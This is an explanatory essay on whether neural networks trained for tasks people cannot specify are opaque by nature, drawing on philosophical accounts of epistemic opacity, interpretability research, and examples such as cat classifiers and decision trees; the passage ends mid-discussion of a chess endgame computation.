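# Whether systems learned for tasks we cannot specify must be opaque

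## Why some systems are trained instead of written, and the argument that this makes them opaque

Machine learning means getting a computer to do a task by giving it examples instead of step-by-step instructions. Its best-known products are neural networks, mathematical functions that can contain billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic process called training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. A system that gets its behaviour this way is called a learned system.

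In ordinary software, a feature exists because a person wrote it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). By contrast, he writes, nobody can say at any precise level why a language model picks one word over another. A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it works. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether learned systems are opaque only for now, because the tools for studying them are young, or permanently, because of the kind of task people train them to do.

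### Adding numbers and recognising cats

People can program a machine to add two numbers. It starts at the right-hand column, adds the two digits, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest, and repeats the process one column to the left. These steps work for numbers of any length and take only a few lines of code. If the machine puts a 7 in the third column, anyone can follow the steps to that column to see why.

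Most people find it easier to tell a cat from a dog than to do long addition. Yet *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), says there is "no obvious way to hard-code the algorithm". A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers between 0 and 255. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels has 1,440,000 of them, and all of them change when the camera moves. They also change with the light, and a cat may be curled up or half behind a sofa. A rule such as "cats have pointed ears" does not help, because some dogs have them too and nobody has explained how to find an ear among the numbers. The lecture sketches earlier attempts that found edges and then corners, and it marks the step after that with a question mark.

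In 2007, telling cats from dogs in photographs looked hard enough for computers to serve as a security test. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) asked website visitors to pick out the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs. People managed it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The designers expected a computer to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing, barring a major advance in machine vision. Computer vision experts in an informal poll thought even 60% accuracy on single pictures would be difficult without such an advance, according to notes on the photographs at Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets.

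It took about a year to pass that mark. In *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, Golle (2008) trained a classifier that was right on 82.7% of the pictures, enough to pass the 12-picture test about one time in ten. By 2014 the winner of a public contest to tell cats from dogs had reached 98.9% with a neural network, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014). Golle chose to measure colour and texture, and training determined only how to weigh those measurements. With the neural network, training also determined what to measure.

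### What training does

Training starts from examples labeled with the right answers. For the cat and dog pictures, the labels came from people at animal shelters across the United States, who had sorted about three million photographs. They could sort the photographs without being able to describe how.

Li and colleagues give a toy example of a four-pixel picture with pixel values 56, 231, 24 and 2. To get a "cat" score, the computer multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. With weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and a constant of 1.1, the cat score is −96.8. Another set of weights gives a "dog" score of 437.9. The computer picks the label with the higher score, "dog", so the weights are bad if the picture shows a cat.

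A loss function measures how far the system's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over all the examples. Training searches for weights that make this number small. In the toy case, raising the weight of −0.5 to −0.4 raises the cat score by 23.1, because that weight multiplies a pixel value of 231. The change helps with this picture but may hurt with others, which is why the loss is an average.

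Gradient descent, the usual search method, calculates for every weight at once which direction of change would lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves each weight a small step in that direction, then repeats the calculation with the new weights, often a great many times. The researchers then test the system on pictures kept out of training and accept it if it does well, though no one has specified what a cat looks like.

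### Inside a neural network

The cat score above is almost a neuron. A neuron in a network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay the same, but the activations change with each picture.

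Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, the second takes the activations of the first, and so on to the output. Without the fixed function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum like the one in the toy case. The designers choose how many layers and neurons there are and how they connect, and training sets the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

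The networks behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that needs a few more terms. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list, as it passes through the network, is the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so that the stream works as a shared memory, a comparison that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses. In simplified form, each transformer layer performs this sum at every token:

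new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head calculates how well every token available to it matches what the head responds to, turns the matches into proportions, and adds information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token that might come next. Because everything enters the stream by addition, researchers can split the final result into the contributions of individual components. Barez and colleagues count this among the reasons transformers suit close study.

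### Reading the numbers and understanding them

Anyone with a copy of a network can print every weight in it, record every activation on any input, and change an activation to see what happens. This is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, so the difficulty in understanding a network is not a lack of access. *Opacity* (Chesterman, 2021), a chapter on law and computer programs, separates this difficulty from two more familiar ones. A company may keep its program secret, in which case an order to disclose it would help, or the program may be too complicated for laypeople, in which case an expert can explain it. Chesterman argues that some machine-learning systems are "naturally opaque", and that neither disclosure nor an expert's explanation resolves this.

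In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) locate the opacity in the finished network. They argue that the training procedure is transparent, and that in a trivial sense the weights are too, since anyone can inspect them, but that people generally cannot say how the network gets from an input to an output. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this prediction opacity. They distinguish it from learning opacity, a poor grasp of how training produced the network, which in their view also remains even with full access. The argument below concerns prediction opacity.

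Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained network's weights and activations to recover the algorithm it carries out. Barez and colleagues require work under that name to deal with the network's internal parts and to test causal claims by intervening on those parts.

A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that stands for something, such as a wheel in a photograph or a place name in a text. A single neuron is sometimes a feature, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features in patterns across many neurons. Unlike neurons, which designers build into the network, features are "hypotheses about variables used by the model" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), so researchers can be wrong about them.

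A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei describes one in a network trained on images, where a neuron that detects cars takes signals from neurons that detect wheels and responds when the wheels are below the car.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what it contributed. If a researcher switches off the wheel neurons and the car neuron responds as strongly as before, then either the proposed circuit is wrong or another part of the network compensates.

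### The opacity argument

The view that learned systems are opaque for good rests on a short argument:

1. People train a system instead of programming it when they cannot specify the task.
2. A system that succeeds at such a task works by rules that people could not state beforehand.
3. Rules that people could not state beforehand they cannot grasp afterwards, even with the system open to inspection.

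Therefore, a system learned for such a task is opaque by its nature.

Specifying a task means stating what counts as doing it correctly, which is different from giving a procedure for doing it. A process is "opaque" to a person, in the philosopher Paul Humphreys's sense, if the person does not know everything about it that matters for knowledge. "By its nature" means that better tools and more patience could not remove the opacity, at least for human beings.

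The three-premise form is a reconstruction, but writers on AI have published similar arguments. Subbarao Kambhampati, in a 2021 essay for Communications of the ACM, starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and objects but cannot explain how, so programmers had no theory to write down, and progress came only when computers could learn from large amounts of labelled data. Kambhampati writes that when systems form their own representations from raw data, "there is little reason to believe that their ...". Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, goes beyond this expectation and holds that it is not possible to know which algorithm a deep network implements, "precisely because the algorithm is developed autonomously during training".

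The third premise moves from "before" to "after". What people could say before the system existed is one matter, and what they can understand once they have it is another. By then their position has changed, because they hold a working system that they can run on any input and take apart. People do sometimes follow what they could not have produced: most readers of a mathematical proof could not have found it themselves. A defender of the premise has a reply, though. Perhaps nobody could state the rules because they consist of too many small considerations for one mind, or because they involve concepts that no human being has. Either obstacle would still be there after training, and a printout of the weights would not remove it. (Worries about sheer number also support a separate argument, from the size of networks, which does not depend on how hard the task is to specify.)

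Different evidence bears on each premise. The first is about practice, so the relevant evidence is which tasks engineers tried to program, where they gave up, and what exactly they could not state. Kambhampati complains of researchers who trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple and well-known rules. If such a system is as hard to read as a cat classifier, the unspecifiable task may not be what causes the opacity. The second premise would be weakened if researchers looked inside successful networks and found familiar rules or crude shortcuts. Kambhampati's essay, published in Communications of the ACM, hints at such shortcuts with the example of a commercial melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles. The third premise is best tested on networks that researchers have tried to take apart. Recovering a single rule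 that nobody had been able to state, and showing through ablations or similar tests that the network really uses it, would refute the premise as a universal claim. It would not show how many other networks could be explained in the same way. Repeated failure would support the premise, but less decisively, because the methods might simply be immature. Barez and colleagues take that second view of the failures so far. They report that explanations of networks are often incomplete and hard to extend to large models, and they call these problems "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

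## What epistemic opacity is

Philosophers began to discuss the opacity of computer methods because of simulations, before neural networks were common in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step to approximate how a mathematical model behaves. Paul Humphreys, whose sense of "opaque" the opacity argument borrows, was concerned that scientists rely on calculations no person can follow from beginning to end. Writers on AI have since adopted the idea, and Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) names it after him.

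### Humphreys's definitions

Humphreys published two definitions in 2009, which Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, quotes in full:

- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X, at that time, fails to know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".
- The opacity is essential exactly when X could not possibly know them all, "given the nature of X".

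Both definitions relate a process to a person trying to follow it. A tax program may be opaque to the person filing a return and transparent to the programmer who wrote it. Plain epistemic opacity also depends on the time, since a new engineer may find the program opaque in March and know it thoroughly by June. Essential opacity depends on X's capacities rather than on the time. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, takes these capacities to stay the same while X's knowledge grows.

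A process is essentially opaque to an agent that has no realistic way around its own limits. Greif warns against taking "essentially" to mean that the opacity belongs to the process alone or would hold in every possible world. Humphreys considered the possibility of a computer-based science that AI systems could follow but people could not, so a network might be essentially opaque to people but clear to another machine.

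Humphreys did not settle which elements are relevant, or what it takes to know one. The verdict on particular cases depends heavily on both.

### A long calculation

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 arrangements of regions had a certain property. Nobody could do this by hand in a reasonable time, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians could not survey the proof. Beisbart (2021) recounts the case in *Opacity thought through*, along with Paul Teller's reply that Appel and Haken did survey every arrangement, using a computer. Whether the proof is essentially opaque to human beings therefore depends on whether they are allowed to use tools.

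Speed matters less to opacity than it may seem. Humphreys sometimes describes computations as too fast for people to follow, but Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that this is true of even the simplest calculation on a modern computer, and that people can read the record afterwards. Schliesser's definition includes a time limit, requiring that the person responsible for a decision be able to survey the steps in a timely manner. That makes sense for a doctor who has to decide this afternoon, but a system that people can understand after a month of study is not opaque by nature.

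Length causes a different problem. Suppose a computer adds two numbers of ten billion digits each, column by column. At one column a second, a person would need more than 300 years to check the sum. If every column is a relevant element, addition is essentially opaque to human beings. Yet anyone who has learned the method understands how each digit of the answer is determined, because the same short rule applies to every column.

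Beisbart describes this kind of trouble as a dilemma for Humphreys. We can divide a computation into a few large parts or many small ones. If the parts are large, such as the state of a simulated ocean on a given date, scientists can read them off the output, so the process is not opaque. If the parts are small, such as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every one of them matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek have tried to repair the definition by basing opacity on justification, so that a process is opaque if people cannot check by hand that its result is correct. This definition is clearer, but very long additions are still opaque under it.

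### A climate simulation

HadCM3 is a climate model from Britain's Met Office that simulates the atmosphere, the ocean and their effects on each other. One study used it to predict that average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Simulating 400 years in half-hour steps takes about seven million steps, each with many calculations. If all of those calculations are relevant elements, the simulation is essentially opaque to people without tools.

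Beisbart thinks that Humphreys's definition is too narrow, because someone could know every step of a process and still not understand why it came out as it did. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. Susan knows that a variable v was above 1 at a certain step, and she knows the value of every variable one step earlier. She may still not see that v passed 1 because it had already been above 0.8 while two other variables were above 0.1. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. By Humphreys's definition, though, nothing in the process is opaque to her.

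Beisbart uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding. On this account, someone who understands why a thing happened can reason about similar cases, from changed causes to results and from changed results to causes. For HadCM3, this would mean working out how the 0.44 metres would change if the modellers altered the formula that stands in for clouds, or what they would have to alter to get 0.32 metres. Scientists know the model's equations and starting state, and they usually have good evidence that the program solves the equations well enough. In that sense they know why it gave 0.44 metres, but they generally cannot work out how a change to the model would affect the result, or what change would produce a given result, without running it again.

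Beisbart gives a smaller example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. A child can learn the rules in minutes, but it is often very hard to understand why a particular pattern appears. This matters for the third premise of the opacity argument, which concerns whether people can grasp a system's rules. Researchers might write down the rules of a trained network and still not understand why those rules produce its results.

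Beisbart therefore defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and used it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A process is not opaque merely because nobody has examined it. Opacity only makes knowledge and understanding difficult, so people can sometimes overcome it.

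One objection is that scientists can answer "what if" questions by changing the simulation and running it again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time: in one test, a single simulated month took about four hours of processor time, even at low resolution. He adds that repeated runs mostly teach scientists rough tendencies, when they often want numbers. Computing time is less of a problem for neural networks, because a researcher can often alter a picture or switch off a neuron and have the new output within a second. Still, collecting many such answers is not the same as being able to work out the next one. Beisbart leaves open whether a person and a computer together could count as the one who understands.

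### Degrees of opacity

Humphreys's definitions give a yes or a no. San Pedro argues that opacity also comes in degrees, because a process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and people can make it less opaque by changing how they treat it. His example is a pendulum. The angle θ of its swing obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the strength of gravity and L is the pendulum's length. Standard methods do not solve this equation, so a computer approximates the swing step by step. For small swings, though, θ and sin θ are almost equal. At 10 degrees they differ by about half a percent. With θ in place of sin θ, the equation has an exact solution:

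θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

where θ₀ is the angle at the start. From this formula anyone with some mathematics can see that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing. The computer's steps have dropped out.

San Pedro considers the objection that the formula describes a new process and leaves the old one as opaque as before. He also accepts that the expert's judgement may have absorbed the opacity instead of removing it. The same doubt arises when researchers explain part of a neural network by a simple rule. They have to show for which inputs the network behaves as the rule predicts. The pendulum formula, for example, fails for large swings, because at 90 degrees θ is 57% larger than sin θ.

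In San Pedro's account, essential opacity is the minimum to which people can reduce the opacity of a process, given their own nature. The opacity argument is interesting only if that minimum is high. Suppose researchers found the rule by which a network recognises cats but could not account for its answers on a handful of strange pictures. Read literally, Humphreys's definition requires knowledge of "all" the relevant elements, so the network might still be opaque, though most people would say that the researchers had explained it.

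### Opacity that does not depend on who is looking

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of an agent, and that improving the agent would not remove it. Others have attributed opacity to a lack of technical skill, to poor working practice or, like Humphreys, to the agent's nature.

A program with too many paths to try may be opaque only to agents who check them one by one. For example, a program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches has 2³⁰⁰ possible paths, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no being or machine could try them all. But an agent does not always have to, because a proof can cover every path at once, just as the rule for adding one column covers every column in a sum.

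If Alvarado is right about some trained networks, they are opaque to everyone, including human beings, which is the opacity argument's conclusion. The argument would still need a different third premise, because the current one goes from what people cannot state to what they cannot grasp, and so attributes the opacity to human limits.

### What is missing from a trained network

With a trained network, too, the answer depends on what counts as a relevant element. If every multiplication counts, a large network is essentially opaque to an unaided person, just as a very long sum is. Creel offers a better way to say what people lack. She distinguishes three forms of transparency:

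- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

People can have any one of these without the others. Climate modellers lose functional transparency when they add "kludges", patches that keep a program working but have no basis in theory. Cosmologists lacked structural transparency when they used two standard software packages for the same calculation and did not know that the code contained errors until they compared the results. Run transparency matters for telescopes that hang from balloons, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics, and nobody could discover this by studying only the algorithm and the code.

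Given the weights and a picture, a person could in principle calculate every neuron's response and the final label. Creel accepts that, at least for smaller networks, people can know this way how the code produces the result. They also know the learning algorithm, but they don't know the algorithm the network has learned, that is, why this long series of multiplications sorts pictures correctly and how much each neuron contributes. Creel concludes that trained networks lack functional transparency.

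This also suggests which elements are relevant. When adding numbers, the relevant element is the rule for adding a column, and a person who knows it can ignore the billions of separate steps. A cat classifier would likewise stop being opaque if someone found the rules that its multiplications carry out. Plain epistemic opacity is easy to establish for such a network because nobody knows those rules yet. Essential opacity is much harder to establish because it requires that people could never learn them.

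Creel makes the weaker claim that a learned algorithm can be difficult for people to understand, and she describes methods that help. Google researchers produced pictures that a network would recognise as dumbbells and found that the pictures also contained arms, apparently because the network had learned from photographs in which somebody was usually lifting the weights. A program called LIME explains single decisions by another system. It might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as the basis for a diagnosis of flu. Such a list can help a doctor, but the diagnostic system itself weighs hundreds or thousands of small factors and does not produce one.

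Creel expects some opacity to remain, because the factors that influence a machine's classifications differ in kind from what people accept as reasons. If she is right, the third premise has some support, since its defenders can say that a network's rules involve concepts no human has. Neither of her examples settles whether she is right, because the arms in the dumbbell pictures were a factor people understood as soon as they saw it, and LIME leaves out the factors in dispute.

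### How a network works and how it came about

The philosopher Florian Boge separates two dimensions of opacity, which roughly concern a network's training and the finished network. The first is "h-opacity" (h for "how"). In a passage that Stein and Raidl quote, Boge ties it to the way a network "automatically alters the instantiated function in response to data" during training. The second is "w-opacity" (w for "what"). By Greif's account, it means having no insight into what a model represents, and Boge regards it as characteristic of machine learning. The builders of a climate model decide at the start that a certain variable will stand for temperature, but nobody decides what a neuron deep inside a network will stand for.

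Greif reads h-opacity more broadly, as ignorance of how a model operates, and adds that people may follow a system's inner workings without knowing what those workings represent. An explanation of a trained network therefore has to cover both, which is why researchers look for circuits (how the parts work together) and features (what the parts represent). Ignorance of either belongs to prediction opacity, because both concern the finished network.

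In their June 2026 paper on learning opacity, Stein and Raidl treat training as a complex system, like the weather or an animal population, and trace the opacity to three properties.

The first is sensitivity to starting conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a formula from population biology, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. A network's weights start as random numbers, and the range they are drawn from can matter a great deal. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned with one setting and failed to learn with another. In a second experiment, the choice changed the error on new examples by up to 12%. They admit that the comparison with the formula is loose, because the experiments concern the method of drawing the weights more than their exact values, and because people can disagree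 about what counts as a small change.

The next property is feedback. Gradient descent changes each weight by an amount that depends on all the other weights, and each change affects the amounts in the next round. This makes the course of training hard to derive mathematically, so researchers run experiments instead. Stein and Raidl list problems with these experiments, including biased designs and badly defined concepts.

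Finally, training depends on the data and their order. A network learning to tell shapes apart may do better on new examples if its training starts with squares and circles and then moves on to more irregular rectangles and ellipses. In another experiment, an imperceptible change to one training picture reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test pictures.

Stein and Raidl argue that nobody could remove these properties without changing how such systems learn, so some of the opacity "may be irreducible". Unlike a meteorologist, a researcher can have a complete and exact description of the process, including the program, the settings and the data, but cannot foresee, even roughly, what a given choice will lead to. Duede and Davey can call the training procedure transparent because they mean the recipe, which people know, whereas Stein and Raidl mean the course that training takes when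 someone follows it. The Game of Life also has clear rules and baffling results.

The arguments for irreducibility vary in strength. Better practice could correct biased experiments and vague concepts. Sensitivity to weights and data is harder to overcome, but it mainly shows that people cannot predict the outcome of training, though they might still be able to explain it afterwards.

### Whether the conclusion carries over to prediction opacity

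Once training ends, the feedback between weights and gradient stops and the weights no longer change. The starting weights and the order of the data have had their effect, and anyone with a copy of the network can read the final weights. Stein and Raidl mention a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny push decides which way it rolls. We can easily see where the ball landed, though it may be impossible to say why it went left. Similarly, anatomists can explain how the lens of the human eye focuses light, even though nobody can retrace the mutations that produced the eye.

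Finished networks have related properties. A change too small for people to see may alter the label a network gives a picture, so small causes can have large effects in use as well as in training. Each word a language model produces becomes part of its next input, which is a kind of feedback. Because different starting weights can lead to different networks, an explanation of one may not fit another. These properties make finished networks harder to explain, but researchers can run one again with a single activation changed, so the full access that Stein and Raidl grant for training is at least as useful after training.

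They confine most of their argument to learning opacity, though they think insight into training would probably help explain predictions too. They close with the broader suggestion that reducing opacity "might be a pipe dream" except by building interpretable systems from the outset. The three properties don't support this for finished networks, because someone could be permanently unable to say why training produced a certain network and still find out how that network recognises a cat.

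### What "by its nature" has to mean

In the opacity argument, "by its nature" has to mean essential opacity, because plain epistemic opacity may last only until somebody finds the missing elements. The opacity also has to hold for human beings in general, including experts who spend years on one network, whatever tools they use. Those tools may include programs that search a network for its rules, or other AI systems that explain it, but they help only if people end up understanding the network. If a machine worked out how a network recognises cats but could not explain it to anyone, the network would still be opaque to human beings.

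The opacity must also be prediction opacity. Ignorance of how training reached its result is not enough, and neither is the inability to check every multiplication by hand. What has to stay out of reach is the algorithm that the network learned, together with what its parts stand for. (Whether scientists can learn about the world from a model that stays opaque, as Emily Sullivan and Eamon Duede think they can, is a separate question.)

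Finally, the opacity has to come from people's inability to specify the task, and not merely from the size of the network.

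## What it means that a task cannot be specified, and whether that causes opacity

An engineer who says that a task cannot be specified may mean one of three things:

- Nobody can state what counts as success. Most readers can tell good prose from bad, but nobody has a definition that would let a computer mark a page. Companies that train chatbots therefore ask people to rate the answers.
- People can state what counts as success, but they know no workable procedure for achieving it. Anyone who has learned the rules of the board game Go can work out who has won, but the rules are little help in choosing a move.
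- The examples and the loss function fit many different solutions. If every cat in the training photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors, a network that only looks for carpet will get every answer right.

### Which tasks people cannot specify

Tasks that people train networks to do differ a good deal in the first two respects.

| Task | Can people state what counts as success? | Can people write a workable procedure? |
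|---|---|---|
| Writing good prose | No, they rely on ratings | No |
| Recognising cats | In words, but not in terms of pixels | No |
| Predicting how proteins fold | Yes | Not for most proteins |
| Playing Go | Yes | Only up to amateur strength |
| Playing chess | Yes | Yes |
| Modular addition | Yes | Yes, in one line of code |

A cat recogniser is right to answer "cat" when the animal in the photograph is a cat. A vet could check this criterion for success by examining the animal. But the criterion isn't defined in terms of pixels, so a computer cannot apply it to a photograph, and people have to supply the labels.

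A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Scientists can score a predicted shape exactly by comparing each atom's predicted position with the position they measure in the laboratory. They could in principle simulate the folding atom by atom, but for most proteins this takes far too long. AlphaFold2, a neural network trained on known shapes, predicts shapes much faster. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a philosophy paper for the journal Synthese, uses it as an example of an opaque system that scientists rely on.

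A program could in principle find the best move in chess or Go by following every line of play to the end, but no computer could finish the search. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching many moves ahead and scoring the positions with rules that its designers had largely written themselves. Nobody managed to write equally good scoring rules for Go, and no program beat a professional on equal terms until AlphaGo, which used trained networks to judge positions.

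Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers train networks on it, although they could easily program it themselves, because a network is easier to study when they already know the right answers.

The opacity argument's first premise is that people train a system instead of programming it when they cannot specify the task. If specifying a task means stating what counts as success, the premise is true of writing good prose but false of protein folding, Go, chess and modular addition. Whether it is true of recognizing cats depends on whether a computer has to be able to apply the statement. If specifying a task means knowing a workable procedure for it, the premise is also true of Go, protein folding and recognizing cats. It is still false of chess and modular addition, because people have trained networks on both despite knowing a procedure.

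The argument is most plausible when read as a claim about tasks for which people lack a procedure. Its second premise is about rules that people could not state, and rules for doing a task are a procedure. Tasks like judging prose also fit this reading. If people had a reliable procedure for telling good prose from bad, they could use it as the definition of good prose.

For nearly every system that learns from a limited set of examples, many solutions fit those examples. This includes a network that has seen only some of the sums in clock arithmetic. The ambiguity results from training on examples, so it cannot be the reason people chose to train, and it does not support the premise.

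### A test for what causes opacity

Even where people cannot specify a task, something else may be making the trained system hard to understand. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) proposes a way to find out which properties of networks cause opacity. Søgaard starts with a model that people already understand, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing a suspected cause from an opaque network is not a good test if there are several causes, because the others can keep the network opaque, just as a book with a difficult subject and long sentences is still hard to read after an editor shortens the sentences.

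One suitable starting model is a small decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions learned from data. In Søgaard's example, the tree sorts coloured blocks. If a block is red, the tree answers 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. If it is blue, the tree answers 0 for a cylinder and 1 for a box. Another suitable model is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs with each answer in the training data and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent.

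Søgaard distinguishes inference-opacity from training-opacity, which closely match prediction opacity and learning opacity. Both depend on what experts can explain, in general, by inspecting the model.

Neural networks usually have five properties that people have blamed for their opacity. Søgaard finds that three of them cause neither kind:

- Continuity means that a network works with smoothly varying quantities. A tree that asks whether someone is over six feet tall and older than 15 does so too, and it is easy to read.
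- Nonlinearity means that the output does not follow the input in a straight line. Many income taxes work like this, with a rate that applies only above a threshold. Søgaard also chains two such functions. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second takes the result, and if that is above 15 it multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. Together they return x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 for values from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. This takes a moment to work out, but it is not opaque.
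- Instrumentality means that nobody has given the network's internal variables a meaning. Søgaard compares them to compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density and which people use without trouble.

Incrementality means training on small batches of examples, one after another, so that the result depends on their order. Søgaard finds that it causes training-opacity. Even in a network with only two parameters (the numbers that training sets), millions of examples may have nudged each one, in an order that nobody recorded. (Some step-by-step methods are exempt, because they guarantee the same result in any order.)

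Søgaard uses a thought experiment to show that incrementality does not cause inference-opacity. Training starts from random weights, so an extremely lucky draw could exactly match a trained network before any training takes place. The two networks would be identical, so people could understand one as easily as the other, even though only one was trained.

Whether people can specify a task depends on the people and the task. If one team trained a network on ratings and another built an identical network from a written definition, neither network would be easier to read than the other. A missing specification can make a network opaque only by changing what training produces, or by leaving people with less idea of what to look for in the network.

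Søgaard finds that only one of the five properties, size, is sufficient for inference-opacity. A Naive Bayes classifier might call a short film review positive because four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones. In a long enough review, more words matter than anyone can keep in mind. Few people could follow a decision tree with thousands of nested questions either. Size does not cause training-opacity, because even in a huge Naive Bayes classifier, each number is a frequency that people can easily recompute from the data.

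Properties that don't cause opacity individually might still cause it in combination. Søgaard replies that small online random forests, which combine several decision trees and update them as new examples arrive, have both instrumentality and incrementality and are still readable. Søgaard found no counterexample in the literature and proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits there is no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

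Inference-opacity is also weaker than essential opacity, because it concerns only what experts can say "upon inspection". Søgaard's results therefore leave open whether the difficulty is permanent.

### A readable judge of jokes

Søgaard does not try the property that matters most for the opacity argument, an unspecifiable task, but the test is easy to apply to it. Suppose that a panel rates 1,000 jokes. The raters find 400 of them funny and cannot say what makes a joke funny. A program then learns a decision tree from the ratings, using only questions that a computer can answer: whether the joke has more than 60 words, contains quotation marks, opens with a question, or names an animal from a fixed list. It looks for the questions that best separate the funny jokes from the rest, and each branch ends in the majority verdict. The tree might have these five branches:

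| Kind of joke | Jokes | Rated funny | Tree's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 words, with quotation marks | 150 | 105 | Funny |
| Over 60 words, without quotation marks | 250 | 75 | Not funny |
| Up to 60 words, opens with a question, names an animal | 100 | 70 | Funny |
| Up to 60 words, opens with a question, names no animal | 200 | 80 | Not funny |
| Up to 60 words, does not open with a question | 300 | 70 | Not funny |

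The tree agrees with the raters on 700 of the 1,000 jokes. Calling every joke unfunny would give 600.

Anyone can read this tree, although nobody has specified the task. A 30-word joke that begins by asking why the chicken crossed the road gets the verdict "funny" because it is short, opens with a question and names an animal. A reader can work out, without running the program, that the verdict would change if a postman crossed the road instead. Beisbart holds that understanding requires this ability to reason about changed cases. A reader can also count the ratings to see where each verdict came from. A system learned for a task we cannot specify therefore need not have either prediction opacity or learning opacity.

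The tree does not explain why people laugh, but the opacity argument is about how the system works, and we can see exactly how the tree works. A more serious objection is that the second premise concerns systems that succeed, and the tree, at 70%, is not very good at judging jokes.

Engineers have used decision trees for more serious tasks whose rules experts could not state. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988), a report for the US Army, describes work on expert systems, programs meant to give the kind of advice a specialist would give. Engineers first tried to build them by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. The specialists were confident that they could state these rules, but Michie and Hayes-Michie think this confidence was mostly unfounded, especially for more complex skills.

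Specialists could still teach by giving well-chosen examples. An algorithm called ID3 turned such examples into decision trees, and engineers used an extended version to classify lymphatic cancers and evaluate test firings of the space shuttle's main engine. Michie and Hayes-Michie say the learned rules greatly improved users' understanding of the subject, but they give no figures for this or for the systems' accuracy.

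If they are right, people later understood what the experts had been unable to state, which contradicts the third premise. The trees may not have followed the experts' own reasoning, but people could see how the trees reached their answers. The experts had made this easier by choosing the features the trees could test, whereas in a modern neural network training also determines the features.

### Exact tasks with obscure solutions

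People can also specify a task exactly and still not understand the solution. Chess theory held that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by reaching a certain set-up. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed by exhaustive computation that the two bishops generally win, if the players ignore the rule that lets either side claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A program can do this computation by starting from positions whose outcome is certain and working back, move by move, to all the positions that lead to them.

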